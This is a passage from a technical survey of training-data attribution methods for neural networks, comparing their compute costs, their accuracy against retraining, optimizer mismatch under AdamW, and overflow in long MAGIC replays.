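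In the table below, $n$ is the number of training examples, $Q$ the number of queries, $C$ the number of checkpoints or trained models, and $T$ the number of training steps, each on $B$ examples. One unit is the computation of one example's gradient, so a training run takes $TB$ units. The counts ignore dot products and most constant factors. The rest of this section explains the methods in the last three rows.

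| Method | Gradients in total | What comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | $(n+1)\,TB$ | repeats with other seeds, if the target is the average run |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | $Qn$ | up to thousands of Hessian-vector products per query |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | $n + Q$ | one fit of the curvature factors |
| TRAK | $C(n+Q)$ | training the models and projecting the gradients |
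| TracInCP | $C(n+Q)$ | storage for the training gradients |
| SOURCE | $Cn + Q$ | $C$ fits of the curvature factors |
| Forward unrolling | $nTB + Q$ | memory for $n$ parameter-sized vectors |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 times $Q\,TB$ | storage for the saved states |
| Data Value Embedding | $TB + Q$ | a backward pass over $TB$ stored gradients |
| In-Run Data Shapley | $T(B+Q)$ | an optional second-order correction |
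| MAGE and SPELL with $b$ replays | 3 to 5 times $b\,TB$, plus $Q$ | $b$ forward passes through training |

A training gradient is the same for every query, so TRAK, TracInCP and SOURCE can compute it once, store it in compressed form and bring in the query at the end through a dot product. The initial computation is large, but each new query adds only its own gradients and a search over the stored ones. SOURCE needs one gradient per query, while TracInCP and TRAK need one at every checkpoint or model.

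Reverse unrolling starts from the query's gradient, and every later operation acts on the vector that develops from it, so the result for one query can't be reused for another. Queries share only the model states. One pass could rebuild each state once and carry many queries' vectors back through it together. But if rebuilding accounts for about two of the three to five training runs, as it would with a two-level tree, each query still needs the equivalent of one to three. The vectors also take up memory, and 1,000 of them would need about 80 gigabytes for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

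### The break-even point on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC needed 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for a single CIFAR-10 query. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, taking 5 to 25 hours, but their total time stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows. MAGIC therefore stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. At 15 minutes per query, it would take 250 GPU-hours for 1,000 queries and 2,500 for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. However, TRAK and EK-FAC were also far less accurate than MAGIC in that experiment.

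The break-even point probably won't hold for other models. One replay of this 12-epoch run equals 36 to 60 passes through the data, while TRAK needs one pass per checkpoint. Going by the table, TRAK should take less compute from the first query unless it uses dozens of checkpoints. But the measured times suggest that computing and projecting a gradient for each image is much slower than ordinary training on this small network. Ilyas and Engstrom say that approximating the Hessian seems to take most of the time for EK-FAC.

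The comparison reverses for large language models, because they typically see most of their data once. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing the gradients of a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as one pretraining run. A replay takes the compute of three to five runs, so MAGIC would need more compute even for one query.

For small training sets, retraining without each example in turn can take less compute than MAGIC. With all random choices fixed, $n+1$ trainings give the exact effect of leaving out each of the $n$ examples on any number of queries. MAGIC needs a replay for each query, and each replay takes as much compute as three to five trainings, so retraining takes less compute once there are more than about $n/4$ queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues computed exact scores for up to 600 queries on their TinyStories model, fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of text.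 Replaying for 600 queries takes as much compute as 1,800 to 3,000 trainings, while retraining without each piece in turn would have taken 2,049.

### One replay for a combined quantity

Many practical questions concern a model's performance as a whole, and then a single replay may be enough. The metagradient of an average is the average of the metagradients:

$$\nabla_w \Big(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} f_q(w)\Big) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\nabla_w f_q(w).$$

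The right-hand side takes $Q$ replays and the left-hand side takes one, which starts from the gradient of the average loss.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use this to decide how much weight each training example should get. Their models are reward models, which predict which of two answers to a prompt people would prefer. They train the model, compute the metagradient of its average loss on a small, carefully chosen target set, and adjust the weights:

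$$w \leftarrow \big[\,w - \alpha\,\nabla_w L_{\text{target}}\,\big]_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and the bracket sets negative weights to zero. They then retrain with the new weights and repeat the procedure. One target set contains 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and coding. Scoring the training data separately for each comparison would take 6,796 replays per weight adjustment instead of one.

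To further reduce the computing resources needed, Driss and colleagues split the run into up to 20 segments and differentiate through one at a time, so each score covers an example's effect only up to the end of the segment. Results were significantly worse when the segments were about as short as a single training step, so an example's effect on later updates evidently mattered for choosing the weights.

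For a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on about 155,000 comparisons by ordinary users, the learned weights lowered the loss on unseen comparisons in these subjects from 0.663 to 0.557. This is a substantial improvement, given that a model that gave both answers an equal chance would have a loss of 0.693. In another test, the weighted model reached a loss of 0.578, while the best model trained on a subset selected with TRAK reached 0.619. This test does not directly compare the accuracy of the scores, because Driss and colleagues adjusted their weights repeatedly, while the selection methods chose a subset once.

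The learned weights also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without any replay at those sizes. The combined quantity can be something other than an average loss. In one experiment, it measured how well the reward model ranked chatbots by quality. Optimizing the weights for this ranking raised the reward model's rank correlation with the true order from 0.541 to 0.625, compared with 0.565 when the target was the usual loss.

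Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, use MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for a robot that learns by imitation. They care about the robot's success rate on a target task, but measuring it would require running the robot many times, and it is not differentiable. They instead use the summed loss on a few demonstrations of the target task. MAGIC scores every demonstration collected so far, and they collect the next batch from the task whose demonstrations have the best average score.

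More demonstrations of the same task eventually add less, so Dass and colleagues recompute the scores after each batch. Smaller batches keep the scores more current but require more replays. On a real robot, choosing tasks this way improved average performance by about 25% over collecting evenly from tasks proposed by a vision-language model. In simulation, it also did better than the average of eight roboticists who planned the collection themselves.

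Neither study checks the individual scores against retraining. Both show that acting on the scores improves the model, which is an application-specific test.

A combined query doesn't show how a training example affected individual outputs. If an example lowers the loss on one test image by 3 and raises it by 3 on another, its combined score is zero, the same as that of an example with no effect. Recovering the separate scores requires further replays.

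### Data Value Embedding: one vector for every use of an example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the queries separate and avoid the replays. They rearrange unrolling so that the query comes in last. Write $g_{t,i}$ for the gradient of example $z_i$ at step $t$. By the unrolled formula, leaving the example out of that one step changes the final parameters by about

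$$e_{t,i} = \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g_{t,i}.$$

This vector is the example's data value embedding. It doesn't depend on the query, so one stored vector can serve any number of queries. The dot product $\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top e_{t,i}$ estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, and the effects of an example's separate uses add up.

Forward unrolling would compute these vectors one at a time, at enormous cost. Wang, Song and colleagues instead replace the Hessian of each minibatch with a sum of products of gradients,

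$$H_k \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_k} g_{k,j}\,g_{k,j}^\top.$$

They call this the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation. It turns the long matrix product into a recurrence that runs from the last step to the first:

$$e_{t,i} = \frac{\eta_t}{B}\Big[\,g_{t,i} - \sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_k}\big(g_{k,j}^\top g_{t,i}\big)\,e_{k,j}\Big].$$

The first term is the example's direct effect on the model. The sum corrects it for every later example, in proportion to how similar the two gradients are. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which loses influence if the model learns much the same thing from many similar texts later, but keeps more of its influence if it remains one of the few on the subject.

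The double sum looks expensive, but one can collect everything that depends on later steps in a single matrix $W$. As Deng and colleagues describe, the procedure starts with $W = 0$ after the last step. Up to the placement of the batch size, at each earlier step it

1. computes $e_{t,i} = \frac{\eta_t}{B}(I - W)\,g_{t,i}$ for every example in the minibatch, and
2. adds $\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t} e_{t,i}\,g_{t,i}^\top$ to $W$.

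With $p$ parameters, $W$ has $p^2$ entries and the whole pass takes on the order of $TBp^2$ operations. For GPT-2 small, $W$ would take up 60 petabytes, the same as the Hessian. A run that uses a million examples would also have to store about 500 terabytes of gradients.

Random projection makes both $W$ and the stored gradients small enough to manage. If each gradient is projected down to 512 numbers, $W$ takes about a megabyte and the million gradients take 2 gigabytes. This works because the recurrence relies on dot products between gradients, which a random projection roughly preserves. Deng and colleagues point out that this fails for AdamW, because AdamW rescales each gradient entry separately and a random projection mixes the entries.

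A replay needs neither the projection nor the curvature approximation, which can cause large errors. In a two-class classifier that gives the correct label a probability of $p_i$, the true curvature with respect to the model's output is $p_i(1-p_i)$, but the approximation uses the squared gradient, $(1-p_i)^2$. The two agree at a probability of 0.5, but the approximation is nine times too small at 0.9 and nine times too large at 0.1. It therefore underestimates how much later examples reduce earlier effects when the model already fits those examples well, and overestimates it when the model fits them badly. These errors balance out on average if the labels occur as often as the model predicts.

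The approximation is meant mainly for losses of this kind. For the squared losses in the two-step TracIn example, it would predict that leaving out A raises the final parameter by 3.5, but leaving out A actually lowers the parameter by 0.5.

Wang, Song and colleagues also prove that the error of unrolling stays bounded no matter how long training runs, if the learning rate falls quickly enough. The proof relies on further assumptions, and the bound applies to the first-order estimate, so it does not cover the error from projection.

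They used the embeddings to compare the influence of different parts of a run. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile, the estimated influence of a batch was high very briefly at the start, then stayed low for much of the run and rose gradually towards the end. It rose late in the run because few updates follow to erode the effect.

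A separate experiment supports this pattern. Choosing better training batches only during the first 4% of the run gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Choosing them only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, gave about the same benefit as choosing them throughout. These results suggest when data matters most, but they don't show that the embeddings rank individual examples correctly.

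### In-Run Data Shapley: scoring during training

If the queries are known before training starts, one can score the examples during the run and save nothing for a later backward pass. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what it would add to every possible smaller group. For a function $U$ that gives the value of a set of training examples, the share of $z$ is

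$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S \not\ni z\\ |S| = k-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Earlier versions measured $U(S)$ by training a model on $S$, which is feasible only for very small models. In-Run Data Shapley applies the rule to each update separately and defines $U(S)$ as the change in the query's loss if only the examples in $S$ contribute to that update. An example's score is the sum of its shares over the run.

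This can divide the effect of a minibatch among its examples, which ideal TracIn could not do. Suppose the first update in the two-step run had used A and B together, with the same learning rate of 0.5. The update averages their gradients, so A moves the parameter by 0.5 and B moves it by 1. The query's loss would fall by 1.375 with A alone, by 2.5 with B alone and by 3.375 with both. A adds 1.375 if it comes first and 0.875 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 1.125. B's share, calculated the same way, is 2.25, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 3.375.

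For larger minibatches, there are too many subsets to try. A Taylor expansion gives the shares directly. Counting a fall in the loss as positive, the share of example $z_i$ in one update is approximately

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_t)^\top g_{t,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\eta_t}{B}\Big)^2 g_{t,i}^\top\,\nabla^2\phi(\theta_t)\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} g_{t,j}.$$

Step-by-step TracIn uses only the first term. In the example, this gives A 1.5 and B 3, which are both too high. The second term accounts for the curvature of the query's loss and splits the overlap between any two examples equally, which lowers the shares to the correct 1.125 and 2.25. In tests on GPT-2, Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that the first-order formula was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss, and the second-order formula within 4%.

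They also found a way to compute the products without forming a separate gradient for each example, using one backward pass for first-order scores and two for second-order scores. With enough GPU memory, the first-order version runs about as fast as ordinary training. But each query needs its own gradient at every step, so this speed is possible only with a few queries or one combined loss. With minibatches of 16 examples and 1,000 separate queries, the queries would need more than 60 times as many gradients as the training.

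Scoring during training doesn't help with questions that come up after training. If a finished model gives a strange answer, someone would have to repeat the whole run with that answer as the query. The original method also assumes SGD, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that it does not extend directly to Adam.

The scores share TracIn's weakness at predicting the effect of removing data. Every update in Wang, Mittal and colleagues' formula starts from parameters produced by training on the full dataset, although they describe the summed value as the loss change in a run that uses only the subset $S$. The Shapley value's guarantee of a fair division therefore applies to credit for the loss changes in the original run, and is little help in predicting what would happen without the data.

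The scores can still be useful for cleaning data. In-Run Data Shapley gave negative scores to about 16% of the text in the Pile, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered it. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues removed the examples with negative scores, training converged significantly faster and produced a better model.

### MAGE and SPELL: replaying a few combinations

For someone who wants separate answers to many queries and keeps the exact derivative, the remaining option is to replay fewer times than there are queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues put all the scores in one matrix $Y$, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. It factors into

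$$Y = V^\top J,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the query gradients at the end of training and $J$ contains the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the weights. MAGIC starts a replay from one column of $V$ and gets one row of $Y$. A replay can equally well start from a mixture $Vz$, with any coefficients $z$, and it then returns $z^\top Y$, the same mixture of rows. An average loss is the special case in which all coefficients are equal.

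The method replays $b$ mixtures and estimates each row of $Y$ by the closest combination of the results. Finding that combination requires the dot product of each unknown row with each result $u$. For query $q$, this dot product is $v_q^\top (J u^\top)$, where $v_q$ is the query's gradient. One pass of forward-mode unrolling computes $J u^\top$ for all queries, because the example weights change only in the direction $u$. Each replay therefore needs one extra forward pass through training, which is not included in the budget of $b$ replays.

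The choice of mixture matters a lot. Suppose two queries have scores $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(0, 2, -2)$ for three training examples.

- Replaying their sum returns $(2, 0, -2)$. The estimate for both queries is then $(1, 0, -1)$, which has a correlation of only 0.5 with the true scores of either.
- Replaying their difference returns $(2, -4, 2)$. The estimates are $(1, -2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2, -1)$, and both have a correlation of 0.87 with the true scores.

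Nobody knows the rows in advance, but the query gradients are available as soon as training ends. MAGE therefore takes the mixtures along which these gradients vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of $V^\top V$. This works well if queries with similar gradients also have similar scores.

MAGE is designed for reconstruction and tries to minimize the total squared error in $Y$. Queries with large scores dominate this error. SPELL is designed for attribution and aims for a high average LDS, in which each query counts equally. For small removals, a query's LDS is roughly the length of the part of its row that the measurements capture, divided by the length of the whole row. SPELL therefore divides each query by the estimated length of its row before choosing a mixture, and updates the estimates after every replay. It follows MAGE for at least the first ten replays, until the estimates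 become usable.

The table shows results for 500 queries. Relative error is the error in $Y$ as a fraction of the size of $Y$, so lower is better. The LDS is for removing 1% of the data. The last two columns show the LDS from replaying random mixtures and from replaying only the first 50 or 100 queries.

| Model and replays | Error, MAGE | Error, SPELL | LDS, MAGE | LDS, SPELL | LDS, random mixtures | LDS, first queries |
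|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 50 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-9, 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Language model, 50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Language model, 100 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

For comparison, MAGIC scored 0.91 and 0.995 with a separate replay for each of the 500 queries. SPELL did better than the alternatives when given few replays, but with a fifth as many replays as MAGIC, it scored only about half as high. With half as many replays as queries, SPELL averaged about 0.70 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and about 0.80 on 600 language-model queries.

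An average LDS also doesn't show how evenly accuracy is spread across queries. Replaying 100 of the 500 CIFAR-10 queries separately gives accurate scores for those 100, with an LDS of about 0.91, but the published average implies an LDS of only about 0.20 for the other 400. SPELL is more evenly accurate, so it suits a survey of many outputs. If a few particular outputs matter most, replaying each of them is the better use of the budget.

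With 100 replays, MAGE reconstructed the ResNet-9 matrix to within 16%, yet its LDS was slightly lower than that of random mixtures. This happened because some queries depend far more on the training data than others. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, row lengths differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter with the longest rows accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 for that quarter, the same as MAGIC, but only 0.35 for the quarter with the shortest rows. SPELL scored 0.76 for the quarter with the longest rows and 0.59 for the quarter with the shortest.

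The same imbalance affects an average loss, because a single replay for the average over these 1,000 images would mostly describe the few hundred with the longest rows. One can check for this before replaying anything, since the lengths of the query gradients ranked the rows by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on the language model.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues compared their methods only with other ways of using replays, so the experiments do not show whether SPELL beats SOURCE or EK-FAC for the same amount of computation. They also say that the amount of computation depends on the number of replays, not the number of queries. This is nearly true, but with 50 replays the LDS fell as they added queries, so keeping the accuracy constant requires more replays.

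Choosing better mixtures could close only a small part of the gap to MAGIC. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tested this by choosing the mixtures with full knowledge of $Y$, giving every query equal weight. With 100 replays for 500 queries, this raised the LDS from 0.45 to 0.52 on the ResNet-9 and from 0.55 to 0.61 on the language model. The queries depend on the training data in too many different ways for 100 mixtures to represent them all.

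## Where attribution along the path fails: optimizer, learning rate and length of training

Following the training path helps only if the formula matches the updates the optimizer made. Most path formulas assume plain SGD, but developers train nearly all current language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the parameters. Even a formula that matches the optimizer is only a derivative, and it predicts the effect of removing an example less accurately as the learning rate rises and the run gets longer. Deng and colleagues measured both kinds of error against trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, where a single update skips the example and the rest of the run stays the same.

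### When the formula assumes SGD

AdamW keeps running averages of the minibatch gradient $g_t$ and of its square, separately for each entry:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}).$$

Both averages start at zero, so AdamW divides them by $1-\beta_1^{t+1}$ and $1-\beta_2^{t+1}$ to correct for the low start. With $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ for the corrected values, $\lambda$ for the weight decay and a small constant $\epsilon$, one step changes the parameters by

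$$-\eta_t\left(\lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right).$$

Momentum alone makes the SGD formula inaccurate. Adam's denominator adds a further error because it contains the square of a gradient to which the example contributed, so the update is not proportional to the gradient.

At the first update of any run, $\hat m_0$ is the gradient itself and $\sqrt{\hat v_0}$ is its absolute value. Apart from $\epsilon$ and weight decay, AdamW therefore moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 3, and a single example contributes 1 of that. Without the example, the entry is 2 and the parameter still moves by the learning rate, whereas the SGD formula predicts an update one third smaller. The example's effect comes later, through the two averages. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and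 a gradient of 3 at the second update in both runs, leaving the example out makes the second update 0.9% smaller.

AdamW-influence, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, follows the change through all three quantities. Let $r_t$ be the response of the parameters, as before, and let a dot mark the response of any other quantity. Giving $z_i$ more weight changes the minibatch gradient at the rate

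$$\dot g_t = H_t r_t + \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{1}[i\in\mathcal{B}_t]\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t),$$

and this change enters both averages:

$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t, \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t.$$

After the same corrections for the low start, the response of the parameters becomes

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,r_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \frac{\hat m_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right).$$

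At the first update of the example above, the two terms in the large bracket are both 1/3 and cancel, as they should.

MAGIC has no such mismatch, because a replay differentiates whatever update the optimizer makes. AdamW-influence brings the correction to Data Value Embedding, which stores one reusable vector for each use of an example. The correction triples the size of the matrix needed in the backward pass and roughly triples the computation. Since random projection does not work with AdamW, the method keeps only a random selection of the parameters. For language models, it averages the scores over ten such selections.

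The table compares the two formulas on models trained with AdamW. Each value is the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects, computed across 200 training examples for the digit classifiers and 50 for the language models, then averaged over queries. The number of updates is calculated from the published dataset and batch sizes.

| Model and data | Updates | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
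|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 78 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 78 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 48 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
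| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 64 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case. The largest relative gain, 500%, was from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be useful. The gains for GPT-2 matter more because they turn a weak ranking into a fairly good one. The Llama models were trained very lightly, since training ended after 64 updates, before the learning rate had finished its planned 100-update increase.

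When the researchers trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, it scored 0.707 for the multilayer perceptron, compared with 0.047 for AdamW-influence. AdamW-influence's advantage therefore comes from matching the optimizer, not from being a better formula in general.

### Learning rate and remaining steps

Choosing the right optimizer raised the multilayer perceptron's correlation only from 0.023 to 0.043 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$. The remaining problem is linearization, because unrolling assumes a proportional response and each update departs slightly from it.

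For a single parameter under SGD, the size of the departure is easy to work out. If leaving out an example has shifted the parameter by $\delta$, the next update turns this into

$$(1-\eta\sigma)\,\delta - \tfrac12\,\eta\,L'''\,\delta^2 + \dots,$$

where $\sigma$ is the curvature and $L'''$ the rate at which the curvature changes. Unrolling keeps the first term and drops the rest. If the shift neither fades nor grows, the dropped terms add up to about $\tfrac12\eta K L'''\delta^2$ over $K$ further steps. The shift is itself proportional to the learning rate, so the error relative to the shift grows with $\eta^2 K$. Twice as many remaining steps double it, and a learning rate ten times as high makes it a hundred times as large.

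The measurements of Deng and colleagues follow this pattern in direction, though not in exact proportion. On the digits, the error in the estimated parameters increased with the learning rate throughout the run. The error was small for examples used near the end, where the ranking of examples within a minibatch became almost perfect at all three learning rates tested. On GPT-2, longer training lowered the correlation more at the higher learning rate. With sequences of 256 tokens and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, doubling the training text, which raised the number of updates from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At $10^{-5}$ it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

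A low learning rate helps, but the networks with the best scores on the digits had barely begun to learn. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so over 78 updates at $10^{-5}$ a parameter of the digit classifiers can move by only about 0.0008.

Linearization may not explain all of the remaining error either. The estimates replace the Hessian with products of gradients and, for most of the models, use only some of the parameters. For the convolutional network trained with SGD, the matching formula reached 0.808 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ but only about 0.61 at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, where linearization error should be negligible. The missing parameters are the most likely cause, since the multilayer perceptron reached 0.97 at the same low rates.

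### Estimating the error without retraining

Measuring the linearization error directly requires retraining without each example. Deng and colleagues instead derive a proxy from the terms that unrolling drops. For parameter $j$, the error that one update adds is of the order of

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert r_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}} + \frac{[H_t r_t]_j^2}{\hat v_{t,j}}\right).$$

The part with $\lVert r_t\rVert^2$ comes from changes in the curvature of the loss and would exist under SGD too. The other part comes from AdamW's denominator, which depends on the square of the gradient. One then adds these terms over all updates after the example is used, assuming for simplicity that later updates leave earlier errors unchanged. All the quantities come from the original run, which needs one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

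The researchers checked the proxy by leaving out each of 4,992 training uses in turn, for both digit classifiers and two learning rates. Its rank correlation with the length of the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it is a good guide to which estimates are furthest off, at least for small networks. Some of the agreement probably reflects timing alone, because errors accumulate for longer after an early use. The proxy also ranks errors by absolute size, so an example with a large effect can have a large error and still get a more reliable score than an example whose true effect is close to zero.

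### Choosing data with a short look-ahead

If errors accumulate with every step, a forecast over a few steps may be more useful than one over the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this on data selection. At each update, they drew a batch of candidates, estimated how much training on each one now would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and kept the best. The estimate combines AdamW-influence's forecast of the parameter change with the validation gradient at the current step, since the later gradient does not exist yet. They compared this online selection with an offline version, which scores all the data over a completed run and then trains a new model on the highest-scoring examples.

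Online selection with a short horizon matched or beat the offline version in all four settings. In one of them, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate instructions and measured perplexity on a question-answering test, where lower is better. Online AdamW-influence with a look-ahead of two steps reached 1.886, against 1.957 for the offline version, 2.029 for online selection with the SGD formula and 2.152 for offline TracIn. When they kept 80% of the candidates, the online and offline versions of AdamW-influence reached 1.933 and 1.939, a difference well within the variation between runs.

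The best horizon also depended on the learning rate. For the multilayer perceptron, it was 5 steps at $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. This would be consistent with a longer look-ahead capturing more of an example's later effect but also adding more error. The longest horizon tested was 25 steps, so the best one at the lowest rate could be longer.

These comparisons vary more than the horizon, however. The online version scores candidates for the model that is about to train on them, while the offline version applies scores from one run to another. The offline version's disadvantage could come from that transfer as much as from accumulated error. The researchers also picked the best $K$ for each setting by validation performance, while the offline version had no $K$ to tune.

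### Overflow in a full run

MAGIC's exact derivative avoids the wrong optimizer and the approximated Hessian, but it can still become useless over a long run. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters for 30,518 updates on web text and arithmetic. As the replay went backwards, the length of the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run this compounds to

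$$1.004^{30{,}518} \approx 10^{53} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.005^{30{,}518} \approx 10^{66}.$$

The largest number the standard 32-bit format can hold is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A gradient that starts with length 1 would pass this limit after roughly 17,800 to 22,200 backward steps, leaving the earliest 27% to 42% of the training text without a usable score. The measured share without a usable score was 44.7%, which is close to what one would expect from 32-bit numbers or from bfloat16, a 16-bit format with almost the same range. The older 16-bit format stops at 65,504 and would have lost more than 90% of the scores.

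A 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about $10^{308}$, so it would have prevented the overflow, but the scores would still have been meaningless as predictions. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which implies that removing one block of 512 tokens would change the loss by that amount, although this kind of model has a loss below 10 even when it guesses at random. Such a derivative can be correct for an extremely small change in the block's weight and still fail to predict the effect of removing the block, which changes the weight from 1 to 0.

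The researchers then repeated an affected run exactly and limited the length of the running gradient during the replay. All scores became finite, but they predicted retraining poorly, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another, each based on only 12 retrained subsets. A standard 95% interval around 0.217 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the test rules out the near-perfect accuracy of shorter runs but not a moderate correlation. Limiting the gradient also shrinks the scores of early blocks relative to those of late ones, which changes what the scores mean. The result shows that this repair failed but is weaker evidence about the exact derivative.

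MAGIC smooths training by adding a constant inside the square root of Adam's denominator, but this did not solve the problem either. In a short stretch of training, a constant of zero gave infinite or undefined scores, and $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. In the full run, the model solved none of the 200 test problems with $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, while ordinary training solved 189. Lee and colleagues found no setting that both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the whole run.

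### What short windows can explain

They therefore restarted training from saved checkpoints and attributed only the new updates. For the 86-million-parameter model with minibatches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. At the growth rate of the full run, 400 steps would make the running gradient only five to seven times longer, so the predictions failed long before any number was close to overflowing.

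Attribution also did badly with smaller minibatches, with an LDS of 0.08 at 64 blocks, but in most of these tests a smaller minibatch meant more steps. In one comparison of 100-step windows, however, the smaller minibatch did better, with an LDS of 0.854 at 128 blocks and 0.570 at 256. The researchers do not single out either minibatch size or the number of steps as the main cause.

At 152 million parameters, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99 in the four 100-step windows mentioned earlier. Each result is based on 48 retrained subsets and eight queries, which is far better evidence than the full-run test provides, though all four windows branch from a single training run. In six windows across both model sizes, the researchers also tried the product of the query gradient and each training gradient at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.10 for the smaller model and was 0.13 and 0.21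 for the larger one, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same subsets. The product still ranked arithmetic among the helpful texts and web text among the harmful ones, so a reader who judged the scores by plausibility would have trusted them.

That comparison disadvantages the simpler method, because the product also ignores how Adam rescales each gradient. SOURCE would have been a stronger baseline, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment.

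The windows also fall short of explaining how the model learned a skill. They use new text, a constant learning rate and larger minibatches than the original run, so they describe a continuation of that run rather than part of it. Within a window, the number of test problems solved changed by a few at most, and the big jump in accuracy came later. The removals typically changed the loss by only 0.08% in the earliest window and about 1.1% in the last. MAGIC predicted these small changes very well, but that is little evidence of what the model learned from thousands of updates together.

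### Longer runs that worked

Other tests show that attribution along the path can work beyond a few hundred steps. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 for 2,000 SGD steps from random parameters, and MAGIC still reached 0.91 with 1% of the images removed. *Bergson* independently tests three methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for what should be about 290 updates. Across 400 retrained models, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. The test was the same for all three, but its fixed seed favours MAGIC.

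The same library's developers applied MAGIC to a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens in about 990 updates. They removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most important for a biology test and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after a random removal of the same size. This is the largest model in any of these tests, but the experiment checks only the highest-ranked tokens.

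How far the parameters can move may be a better guide to where attribution fails than the number of steps. For Adam, the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a rough upper limit on how far each parameter moves.

| Adam run | Updates | Sum of learning rates | LDS of MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories fine-tuning, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 256 | 0.0007 | 0.995 |
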